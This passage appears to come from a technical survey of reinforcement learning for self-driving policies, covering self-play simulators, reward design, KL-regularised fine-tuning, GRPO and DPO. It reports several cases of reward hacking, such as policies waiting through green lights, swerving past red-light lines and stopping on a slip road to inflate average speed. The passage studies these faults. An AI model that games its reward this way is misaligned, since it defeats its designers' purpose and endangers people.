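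An engineer can change a trained policy's driving style without retraining it, by changing its inputs. GIGAFLOW has 12 such inputs. Lowering the red-light input makes the car more likely to run red lights, and lowering the comfort input makes it turn more sharply. Other inputs describe the vehicle, so the same network steers a narrow vehicle through a gap and takes a wide one by another route.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 200 random settings of the reward inputs through nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting trajectories to see which inputs mattered most. The preferred position within the lane explained the most variation, followed by how close the car had to get to its goal. They also suggest tuning the inputs until the policy drives like a particular human. That would amount to inverse reinforcement learning with 12 unknown numbers, and different settings could fit the same recordings.

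Reward conditioning is the closest these systems come to a control for a traffic rule, but it only adjusts how strongly the policy prefers to follow the rule. A high red-light setting heavily penalises running the light, so the policy should rarely do it. However, the softmax still gives every action some probability, and in an unusual scene the policy may not respond to the setting as expected. Settings outside the training range are untested.

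### Harder roads and camera images

Researchers extended GIGAFLOW's approach in several directions in 2026. TerraZero, from the company Applied Intuition, made the simulated world more varied. GIGAFLOW's scenes contained only copies of the policy and stationary obstacles. TerraZero fills its scenes with construction zones, crashed cars, parked cars and jaywalking pedestrians that follow hand-written rules. Its street maps come from CARLA and from Waymo and nuPlan recordings, but it doesn't use the recorded driving.

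Some evidence suggests that training on more maps helps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the collision rate of policies trained without human data fell from 46.6% with 10 maps to 7.6% with 50,000 when they were tested among simple reactive cars. Wu and colleagues report that TerraZero is the first fully learned policy to rank top on both val14, nuPlan's standard test set, and InterPlan, which tests rare situations such as construction sites.

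TerraZero simulates 1.3 million agent steps per second on one GPU and 2.8 million on eight. Wu and colleagues list GIGAFLOW at 530,000 on eight GPUs, but that was its speed before filtering. With filtering, GIGAFLOW reached 1.2 million, which makes TerraZero a little over twice as fast.

These policies receive a list of objects, but a real car has to work from its sensors. The simulator *Gigapixel*, described in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, June 2026), gives the policy images instead. It draws cars as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips, which allows 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU. Running RL directly on a large image network was still too slow, because the network itself needs so much computation at each step.

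Rowe and colleagues therefore split the training between a teacher and a student. A small *teacher* learns by self-play from object positions. The *student*, a network that sees only the images and basic information such as its own speed and route, then drives every car in the scene. At each point, a second copy of the simulator starts from the same situation, and the teacher drives from there to produce the trajectory that the student should have chosen. This is DAgger with a trained policy in place of the human expert, so the labels take very little effort to produce. Finally, they retrain only the student's perception layers, so that real photographs produce the same internal signals as the box drawings.

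The self-play student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test with photorealistic images, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained on human trajectories. But on the most extreme scenes the student did worse, scoring 21.6 compared with 32.5.

DriveZero, from the carmaker Xiaomi, also trains a teacher and a camera-only student, but teaches the student to see and the teacher to drive separately before combining them. The teacher has 5.7 million weights and trains with PPO in up to 196,608 parallel worlds built from nuPlan recordings. Its reward at each step is

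$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big),$$

where $h_t$ is a penalty for a serious event, $d_t$ is 1 if that event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, compliance with rules, and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a zero on any one wipes out the others. In a weighted sum, five perfect scores could make up for it. Six scores of 0.9 multiply to only 0.53, so the car has to do well on all of them at once.

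The teacher can also look ahead while driving by sampling several actions, simulating each one briefly and using its critic to estimate what follows. It switches from its usual action only if an alternative scores better by a set margin. This raised its average nuPlan score slightly, from 93.01 to 93.57. The policy already outscored the replayed human drives without looking ahead.

The student learns from the teacher's trajectories. The teacher can also drive the same scene towards a different goal, for example by turning where the recorded car went straight, which gives the student examples that are not in the human recordings. On NAVSIM the student scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 after training on extra simulated scenes. It scored 46.6 on HUGSIM. The Xiaomi team describes this as driving without human trajectory supervision. That is true of the training targets, but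 the teacher's goals during training still came from where the human driver later went. The part of the student that ranks its candidate trajectories was also trained on NAVSIM's scoring formula, so the student's half-point lead over humans on that formula is weak evidence of better driving.

GIGAFLOW's code was not public, which made it harder for outsiders to use. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, presents an open version from the car-parts supplier Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University. It reports that training only on CARLA maps is enough to match the benchmark results of GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero, and that its training recipe needs one GPU instead of the original eight. On eight GPUs, the open version runs 10.5 million agent steps per second, nearly four times as many as TerraZero, though newer hardware may explain part of the difference. The reproduction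 makes it much less likely that GIGAFLOW's results depended on an undocumented detail of Apple's software. It also shows that a policy can do well on these benchmarks without thousands of real street maps.

### What simulated driving leaves out

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and say that self-play policies have to be transferred to real vehicles before anyone can make claims about their real-world performance. The most obvious gap between their simulation and real driving is perception. Their simulator shows each road user the 20 nearest others, even when objects are in the way. At the corner with the parked van, the policy would normally receive the hidden pedestrian's position, so it would have little reason to learn to slow down for a blind corner.

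A camera-only student can end up with this gap too. Suppose someone is behind the van one time in ten and, when there, always steps out. A teacher that sees behind the van brakes then and drives on otherwise. The student's images look the same either way, so if it copies the teacher's choices, it learns to brake with a probability of 0.10. Under the rewards in the earlier example, it should brake every time.

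Real people also behave differently from copies of the policy. GIGAFLOW's pedestrians were small vehicles controlled by the same network as the cars, and that network had never encountered a human. The policy scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of the realism of simulated traffic, ahead of several models trained on human data, so it resembles human driving in some ways. But *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

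The benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting better interaction with other cars. The Xiaomi team uses self-play for DriveZero's real-world deployment because replayed and rule-based cars don't respond as real drivers do. Self-play brought little benefit on nuPlan. The team attributes this to nuPlan's cars following simple rules, which means better interaction earns no extra points.

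## How faults in a reward show up in the driving

In a written reward, a penalty works as a price. Suppose running a red light saves a car $g$ points' worth of time, and a penalty of $c$ points follows with probability $p$. A policy that maximises its expected return runs the light whenever

$$g > p\,c.$$

If waiting at a red light loses the car 2 points and running it carries a 1% chance of a 100-point collision, the expected loss from running it is 1 point, so the car goes. Adding a fine of 0.5 points for every crossing doesn't change this, but a fine of 1.5 points makes the car wait. The traffic code forbids crossing in all of these cases, and the designer may have meant the fine as a ban too, but training uses only its size. A penalty can also fail to register the offence at all, in which case $p$ is zero and the size of $c$ doesn't matter.

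### How many crashes a reward accepts

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out how heavily published driving rewards penalise a crash. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

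Their simplest test compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the higher return to the trip that ends in a crash. This happens whenever the reward for half a trip's progress exceeds the penalty for the collision.

A second test finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, called the *indifference point*. If $q$ is the share of trips that succeed, then at that point

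$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

On an example 1 km route, a successful trip returns 100, staying parked returns 0, and a crash halfway returns −50 (50 for progress minus 100 for the collision). Driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability of success, $q$, satisfies $100q = 50(1-q)$. Then $q$ is one third, so there are two crashes for every successful trip. Those three trips cover 2 km, because each crashed trip ends after half a kilometre. Under this reward, driving therefore scores as well as parking even with one crash per kilometre.

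For the same reward to require a million kilometres per crash, each crashed trip must cancel out the points from nearly a million successful ones. At 100 points per trip, the collision penalty has to be about 100 million points. In general, the penalty must equal the total the car earns over the intended distance between crashes.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The comparison is rough because the estimate multiplies that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for alcohol. One of the nine rewards was also for a racing game, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. These details hardly matter with a difference this large.

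The indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. Even with a small penalty, a policy earns more reward by avoiding collisions when doing so sacrifices almost no other reward. GIGAFLOW's cars drove millions of kilometres between incidents, although a collision lost them only a few points. The size of the penalty matters when safety and progress conflict. With a penalty of 100, the policy will take an extra 1% chance of a collision for any gain above 1 point.

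Raising the penalty may teach the car not to move. An untrained policy might crash ten times per kilometre. At 100 million points per crash, parking scores much better than driving, and a parked car never gathers the experience it needs to improve. In a similar case, *DriveMind* (2025) trained a policy on a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the car ended up at almost zero speed. But that reward gave no points for progress, so the result is only weak evidence about large penalties in rewards that do.

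Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives well, or raise the penalty gradually. In the 1 km example, driving earns more than not driving as long as the penalty is below 100 for a policy that crashes once per kilometre, or below 100,000 for one that crashes once per 1,000 km. The penalty can grow with the policy's skill until it reaches its true value, so starting with a lower penalty doesn't change the final training objective. This seems right in principle, but they didn't test it. The approach would also get harder towards the end, when a single crash outweighs the reward from a million kilometres and most batches of training data contain no crashes.

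Three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving rewards still added up their terms. None of the papers they reviewed strictly enforced a speed limit. Instead, the penalty grew with the excess speed, so a policy could exceed the limit slightly for a small penalty. Treating the limit as a hard constraint would stop the policy from trading speeding against the other terms. They also found no automatic way to check a reward for faults, only the manual tests from 2021.

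### Rewards for driving a certain way

Much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at the end, which makes learning slow. Designers therefore add small rewards along the way for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, a practice called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found clear cases in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the lane centre, overtaking, keeping their distance or steering straight, and penalised them for changing lanes.

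A reward term can encourage the wrong behaviour in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The original CARLA reward penalised overlap with the opposite lane, so it also penalised a car for crossing into that lane to get round a broken-down lorry. In the racing game, the reward favoured the middle of the track, and the cars stayed there instead of taking the fastest line.

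Shaping can also reward a car for making no progress. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for every metre the car gets closer to its destination and takes nothing away when it moves further off. A car driving in circles then keeps earning points on half of every lap. If the car also loses 1 point for every metre it moves away, each lap adds up to zero. Shaping of this second kind, like the function $h$ in inverse reinforcement learning, can't change which policy is best. None of the eight closely studied papers with clear shaping discussed any such guarantee.

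Knox and colleagues saw no blatant reward loopholes in the driving literature and suspected that designers had removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had tuned their rewards that way. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) identifies a loophole in the reward of Roach, a popular CARLA planner. That reward favours driving at the ideal speed at every step, and the ideal speed at a red light is zero. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and green for short ones. Some policies learned to sit through the green light and collect more reward at the next red. Many of them eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still approached green lights unusually slowly, presumably because arriving on red brought more reward.

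Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for behaviour that earns the reward as written but defeats its purpose. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the policy is to blame for correctly optimising a faulty reward.

When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the amount of data in each update, training on the Roach reward got stuck. On many routes the car didn't drive at all, since a stationary car still earned the rewards for position and orientation, and the driving score fell from 34 to 2. Their replacement pays only for progress along the route:

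$$r_t = \Delta_t \prod_i m_{t,i} - T.$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step, and the factors $m_{t,i}$, between 0 and 1, reduce the reward for lesser offences such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts a penalty of $T = 1$. The reward for a route totals at most 100 points, so waiting at a green light adds nothing. Policies trained with the new reward scored 38 with the larger updates, and 64 after much longer training.

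If running a red light ends the drive, the car never gets to use the time it saved, so $g$ falls to zero and even a small penalty is enough to deter the violation. The reward still fails the parking test, because crashing halfway returns 49, more than the 0 for staying parked. The car also loses fewer points for a crash later in the route, at most 11 once 90% is complete.

### Self-play in Tartu

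In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues published an unusually detailed account of which traffic rules a policy learns from a written reward and which it doesn't. They hope to run their policy on a real car in the Estonian city of Tartu, so they trained it by self-play on a map with 436 km of the city's lanes. Each training scene put 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, into a 200 m square with parked vehicles and with pedestrians who followed fixed paths. The policy chose an action every tenth of a second and received these rewards:

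| Term | Reward | Range of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | +0.25 for each one reached | none |
| Hitting a vehicle | $-C(1 + 0.1 \times \text{speed in m/s})$ | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | $-C(1 + 0.1 \times \text{speed in m/s})$ | 0 to 1 |
| Red light | $-C$ for crossing the line | 0 to 1 |
| Discomfort | $-C$ per step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | 0 to 0.01 |
| Lane position | small reward per step near a preferred position, turning into a penalty further away | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
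| Lane direction | about $-C$ per step when facing backwards, tiny reward for facing along the lane | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Movement | up to +0.00025 per step above 2.5 m/s | none |

As in GIGAFLOW, each vehicle had its own randomly sampled coefficients and received them as inputs. For the tests, the researchers set the penalties to their maximum.

The reward has no term for giving way. The researchers left it out partly on purpose, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs, and they didn't want cars to stop at a give-way line when the road was clear.

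Training did penalise running red lights, but the policy still committed many red-light violations in CARLA. The researchers watched 110 of them, and in about 84% the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction. The training simulator penalised only cars that touched the line during red, so the policy wasn't trained to avoid these violations.

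The other 16%, or about 18 cases, were reward hacking. In the training simulator, the red line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The car swung into the oncoming lane, drove past the end of the line and went through the red light without the line-crossing penalty. If the direction term applies in the oncoming lane, the car would lose about 0.5 points for two seconds there, half the line-crossing penalty. The detour is therefore penalised less than running the light from the correct lane, even though it is more dangerous and breaks a second traffic rule.

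At stop signs, the policy mostly stopped only if another vehicle was coming. Of 117 violations the researchers watched, 62% happened when there was no other vehicle at the junction that the car had to respond to. In another 24%, the car stopped for traffic, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and endangered others.

To test priority, the researchers built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both held their speed. The side road had a line requiring its driver to give way. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy and ran the scenes again, the yielding changed in only one scene. The policy received the position of every line as an input, but there's no sign that it used them to decide who went first.

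The car did somewhat better with pedestrians, stopping in 39% of the 64 scenes where someone stood waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was walking across, the car stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%.

The policy almost always turned from the correct lane. In 128 scenes where it started in the wrong lane, it failed to change lanes only once, although for left turns it often changed lanes only one to three seconds before turning.

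### Which rules appear without a reward

Stopping for cross traffic and passing behind a pedestrian both avoid a collision, which the reward directly encourages. When two cars meet at a junction, though, they can both reach their waypoints without crashing whichever goes first, so the reward is almost the same for the lawful order and the unlawful one. The cars still need some way to settle who goes first, perhaps based on speed or distance, but the reward doesn't favour the rule in the traffic code. It gives even less incentive for a full stop at an empty junction, which takes time and earns nothing.

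The rule about turning lanes probably came from the waypoints, although it looks as if it emerged without a reward. The simulator generates waypoints from a network of lanes that contains only legal connections, so a car that follows its waypoints is on a legal route.

A policy also may not learn human driving conventions even with more training. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, policies trained with and without a penalty for departing from human driving reached their goals about equally well, but without the penalty, the policy's action probabilities moved steadily further from those of human drivers throughout training.

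Vehicles with a higher road-edge penalty hit the edge less often, but only up to a coefficient of 0.25. Above that, the penalty already outweighed any reward a vehicle could gain by hitting the edge, so raising it further made no difference.

Collisions also depended on the other driver's coefficient. Pairs in which both vehicles had a coefficient below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a coefficient that low, although fewer than one pair in five included such a vehicle.

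Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red, which would also cover cars that pass beside the line, and another for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Giving way is harder to reward because they have not yet found a general algorithm for determining whether a car gave way. They suggest learning it from human driving instead.

They also suggest longer training and larger networks, which seems less promising for these faults. Enlarging a network doesn't supply a rule that the reward leaves out, and it may make the network better at finding loopholes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found this in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The purpose was to keep the average journey short, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, while larger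 ones kept the car stopped on the slip road.

Stopping can give a higher average speed than merging. If ten cars drive at 30 m/s and one stands still, the average is 27.3 m/s. If the car merges and all eleven slow to 27 m/s, the average is 27 m/s. But the stopped car never finishes its journey, and as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out for the same scenario, it also blocks everyone behind it. The policies switched abruptly from merging to stopping as the networks grew, so tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning.

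*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model of simulated drivers. An early version raised its speed score by stopping most of the vehicles. The researchers noticed this because they also counted how many vehicles were barely moving.

Larger networks don't always do worse under a faulty reward. Pan and colleagues tested nine such rewards in traffic and other settings, and larger networks did worse on the true goal with five of them. GIGAFLOW's network was about ten times the size of the Tartu network but ran very few red lights, under a reward that Sisask and colleagues believe was very similar. They don't explain the difference.

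### Training on the benchmark score

Yang and colleagues say that developers who refine a cloned policy with reinforcement learning commonly use a benchmark's composite score as the reward, but warn that this score can rise because the policy exploits one easy component. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined several planners before and after this kind of training.

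The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to the direction of travel. A test of this gap used 42 pairs of plans built to match on everything the score measures, but one plan in each pair went the wrong way, for 8.8 m on average. The average scores differed by 0.00002.

The next table gives results for three planners after cloning and again after reinforcement learning. Higher values are better except for heading jitter, which measures how unevenly the planned path turns.

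| Planner | NAVSIM score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive's score rose while its planned paths became much less steady and more of them went the wrong way. Qwen-Drive showed the same changes to a smaller degree, though its drop in direction compliance is too small to count as evidence. NoRD trained on the same score as ReCogDrive but improved on all of these measures, so a gap in the reward allows behaviour to get worse but does not force it to. NoRD started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct, and it can only choose from a fixed list of trajectories taken from human driving.

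Comfort counts towards the score only as a pass or a fail, so a plan that passes earns nothing more for a smoother ride. The planners failed the comfort check in just 0.14% of evaluations.

NAVSIM also scores the motion of a simulated car that follows the plan through a controller, which smooths out much of the plan's unevenness. Zhu and colleagues ran 288 closed-loop scenes with and without a controller. With the controller, reinforcement learning reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly along each plan, the same training increased the number from 26 to 111.

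Zhu and colleagues haven't isolated the cause, but in earlier runs without the controller, about 83% of the plans had the car slowing down after the first half-second. But every half-second a new plan replaced the old one, and on average it set a speed 2.2 m/s higher than the old plan had predicted for the same moment. The car kept putting off the braking, and in the junction scene they illustrate, it left the road.

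## Training on demonstrations and reward together

In the planners that Zhu and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning could raise a score while making unscored qualities worse. To guard against this, developers usually first train a policy to imitate human driving and freeze a copy of it, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then train the policy further on a reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference. The penalty gives qualities that the reward omits, such as a steady path, a better chance of surviving.

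The usual measure of departure is the *KL divergence*:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree on every probability, and it grows as $\pi$ moves towards actions that the reference makes unlikely.

### What the penalty does at a stop sign

For a single choice, training looks for the policy that maximises

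$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}.$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$ over all actions, and let

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

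Then $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy and a KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi = \pi^*$ maximizes $J$. If the reference gives every action the same probability and $\beta = 1$, $\pi^*$ is given by the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose 30% of recorded drivers stop fully at a stop sign, 69% roll through and 1% ignore it (invented figures). The reward is 1 for a full stop and 0 for anything else, and $\beta = 0.5$.

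| Action | Clone | Clone × $e^{r/\beta}$ | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.30 | 2.217 | 76% |
| Roll through | 0.69 | 0.690 | 24% |
| Ignore the sign | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.3% |

A policy that always stopped would earn a reward of 1 instead of 0.76, but a penalty of 0.60 would reduce its total to 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the mixture in the table.

So the best policy under this objective still illegally rolls through about one stop in four. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.25 cuts the rate to 4%, and reducing it to 0.1 cuts it to about one in 10,000. The rate can't reach zero while $\beta$ is positive and the reward is finite, and each reduction in $\beta$ also weakens the protection for everything the reward leaves out.

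If this car always took the most probable action, it would stop every time. But at a sign where only 5% of drivers stopped fully, the same training raises the probability of a full stop to 28%, so the car would always roll through. Whether it obeys the rule depends on how many people obeyed it at similar signs.

Multiplication also means that an action with zero probability in the reference stays at zero, however large its reward. An action with a tiny probability stays unlikely unless its reward is large. If the clone assigns a probability of one in a million to crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, a reward of 1 raises that to about seven in a million, and even odds would take a reward of about 7. The policy would also have to try the manoeuvre by chance before training could reinforce it.

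### Thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, published by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues in June 2026, measures how much human driving data the reference needs. In their method, *spiced self-play*, the clone serves only as a reference. A new policy trains from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving. It earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road.

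The smallest useful reference came from 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes of driving. The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes where all other road users replayed their recorded movements. They compared each policy with SMART, an imitation model with additional closed-loop training.

| Method | Human driving | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
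| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | full dataset, about 1,250 hours | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more often. The share of drives that reached the goal without any collision or road departure was almost the same with 30 minutes of human data (96.8%) as with none (96.7%).

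The cars' driving style changed more clearly. Without human data, they rushed to their goals in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds with it. Human data cut their average error relative to the human along the direction of travel from 13.3 m to 5.6 m. The paper also describes longer following distances and more yielding at junctions, based on watching videos. A clone can be a useful reference even if it drives poorly, since the 30-minute clone completed only 37% of the test drives cleanly by itself.

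Cornelisse and colleagues also report milder crashes, with 2.0% of at-fault collisions changing the car's speed by more than 15 mph, down from 23.3%. These figures need checking because the shares reported for self-play alone imply an average change of at least 2.5 m/s, but the paper gives 2.1 m/s.

The advantage over imitation also nearly disappears in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the policy with 30 minutes of data caused collisions in 2.6% of drives, compared with 2.7% for SMART on the full dataset and 4.9% for self-play alone. Because the other traffic is replayed, the tests only partly substitute for driving among people. The policy's inputs contain no traffic lights or signs, so the tests don't cover those rules.

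### The order of the two policies

Spiced self-play uses $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the reference first, so the formula for the stop sign doesn't apply. This version becomes very large when the policy gives almost no probability to something the clone does often. For a single choice with penalty weight $\lambda$, the best policy gives each action in the reference the probability

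$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\mu - r(a)},$$

where $\mu$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

At the stop sign, a weight of 0.5 gives 71% full stops, 28% rolling and 0.4% ignoring the sign, close to the earlier result. But at 0.075, the weight that Cornelisse and colleagues used, the car still rolls through 5% of the time with the reference first, compared with about four times in a million with the policy first. Putting the reference first therefore preserves common human habits much more strongly, including unlawful ones.

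Putting the reference first also allows more new actions. Suppose the clone never performs some manoeuvre that earns a reward of 2. With the policy first, the manoeuvre's probability stays at zero. With the reference first and a penalty weight of 0.5, the best policy uses the manoeuvre 68% of the time, though training still has to discover it.

*SPACeR* puts the policy first. Its reference is a large imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset, which sees the whole scene, while the policy sees only what is near its own car. SPACeR also adds a reward of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ for actions the reference makes likely. Adding this term to $J$ changes the best policy for a single choice to

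$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta$ and no other reward, the formula squares the clone's probabilities at the stop sign and then rescales them. The extra term therefore exaggerates what most people do, raising the probability of rolling through from 69% to 84% and lowering the probability of a full stop from 30% to 16%.

The experiments fit this. On a Waymo test that scores the realism of simulated traffic from 0 to 1, a policy trained with the task reward alone scored 0.70. Policies trained with a goal reward scored 0.69 when the likelihood term was added and 0.73 when the KL penalty was added, so most of the benefit came from the KL penalty. Training with the likelihood term alone also made the policy's actions less varied.

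In the main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741, self-play alone 0.710 and the best imitation model 0.766. SPACeR's network has only about 65,000 weights and simulates traffic roughly ten times as fast as the imitation models. Spiced self-play scored 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, compared with 0.680 for its baseline. The two projects differ in data, network and length of training, so these gains don't show which order is better.

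### Comparing trajectories in groups

Most reinforcement learning that refines cloned driving policies uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a variant of it, according to Yang and colleagues. GRPO does without the critic that PPO usually needs. It samples several trajectories for the same scene and compares each score with the group's average. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FocusDrive*, define the advantage of trajectory $i$ as

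$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \delta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation and $\delta$ a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose four trajectories score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0, where the last one hits a parked car. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.377, so the advantages are about 0.66, 0.40, 0.66 and −1.72. Training makes the first three more likely and the collision much less likely.

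Each trajectory's advantage depends on the scores of the others in its group. If the fourth trajectory scores 0.7 instead of 0, the average rises to 0.825 and the second trajectory's advantage falls from 0.40 to −0.30. Training now makes the second trajectory less likely, although its score is still 0.8.

If all the plans in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. This happens on an empty road where every plan is good, and in a hard scene where every plan crashes. If a policy produces a safe plan only 1% of the time, a group of eight plans has a 92% chance of containing none.

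Similar scores can give large advantages when the formula divides by the standard deviation, although Yang and colleagues say the advantages will be small. Scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 give the last trajectory an advantage of 1.73, equal in magnitude to that of the collision above, so a trivial difference can drive a full-sized update. SCORP, a method in their survey, adjusts or holds back updates according to how much the scores in a group vary.

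In FocusDrive, a vision-language model names an important object, points to it in the image, states a plan and writes out a trajectory. Training starts with cloning and continues with GRPO, using the NAVSIM score as the reward and a KL penalty for diverging from the clone. The score rose from 88.9 to 91.1. Most of the gain came from staying on the drivable area (96.8 to 98.8) and keeping a safe time to collision (95.5 to 97.7). Under NAVSIM's second version, which Liu and colleagues didn't use as the reward, lane keeping fell from 97.8 to 97.1 and progress from 86.7 to 84.9.

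A different approach avoids the need to stumble on a good trajectory. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, score all 16,384 trajectories on a fixed list in every training scene. Their planner, ZTRS, follows the gradient

$$\sum_a A(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid o),$$

which includes every candidate instead of a sample. They can compute all the scores in advance because nothing in a NAVSIM scene reacts to the car. The method would be impractical in an interactive simulator.

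ZTRS scored 85.3 on NAVSIM's standard test under the second version's formula, compared with 75.0 for a simple sampling method that used the same list. On a harder test set, ZTRS beat a similar planner trained with human demonstrations by 45.5 to 41.7, although it made less progress along the road. ZTRS doesn't start from a cloned policy, so no earlier training has pushed the probability of unusual manoeuvres close to zero. Human driving still influences it indirectly, because the list comes from clustering human trajectories and ZTRS can't choose a manoeuvre that isn't on it.

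### Learning from preferences and takeovers

It can be easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to score either one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on such pairs without first building a reward model. It uses the formula for $\pi^*$ in reverse. Rearranging it gives

$$r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z,$$

so the ratio between a policy and its reference already implies a reward. A standard model of preferences assumes that people choose $w$ over $l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The unknown term $\beta \log Z$ cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the loss for one pair:

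$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]\right).$$

Suppose people compare a full stop at the stop sign with rolling through, and prefer the full stop 73% of the time. That implies a reward difference of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 76% and 24% from the earlier table fit these preferences exactly.

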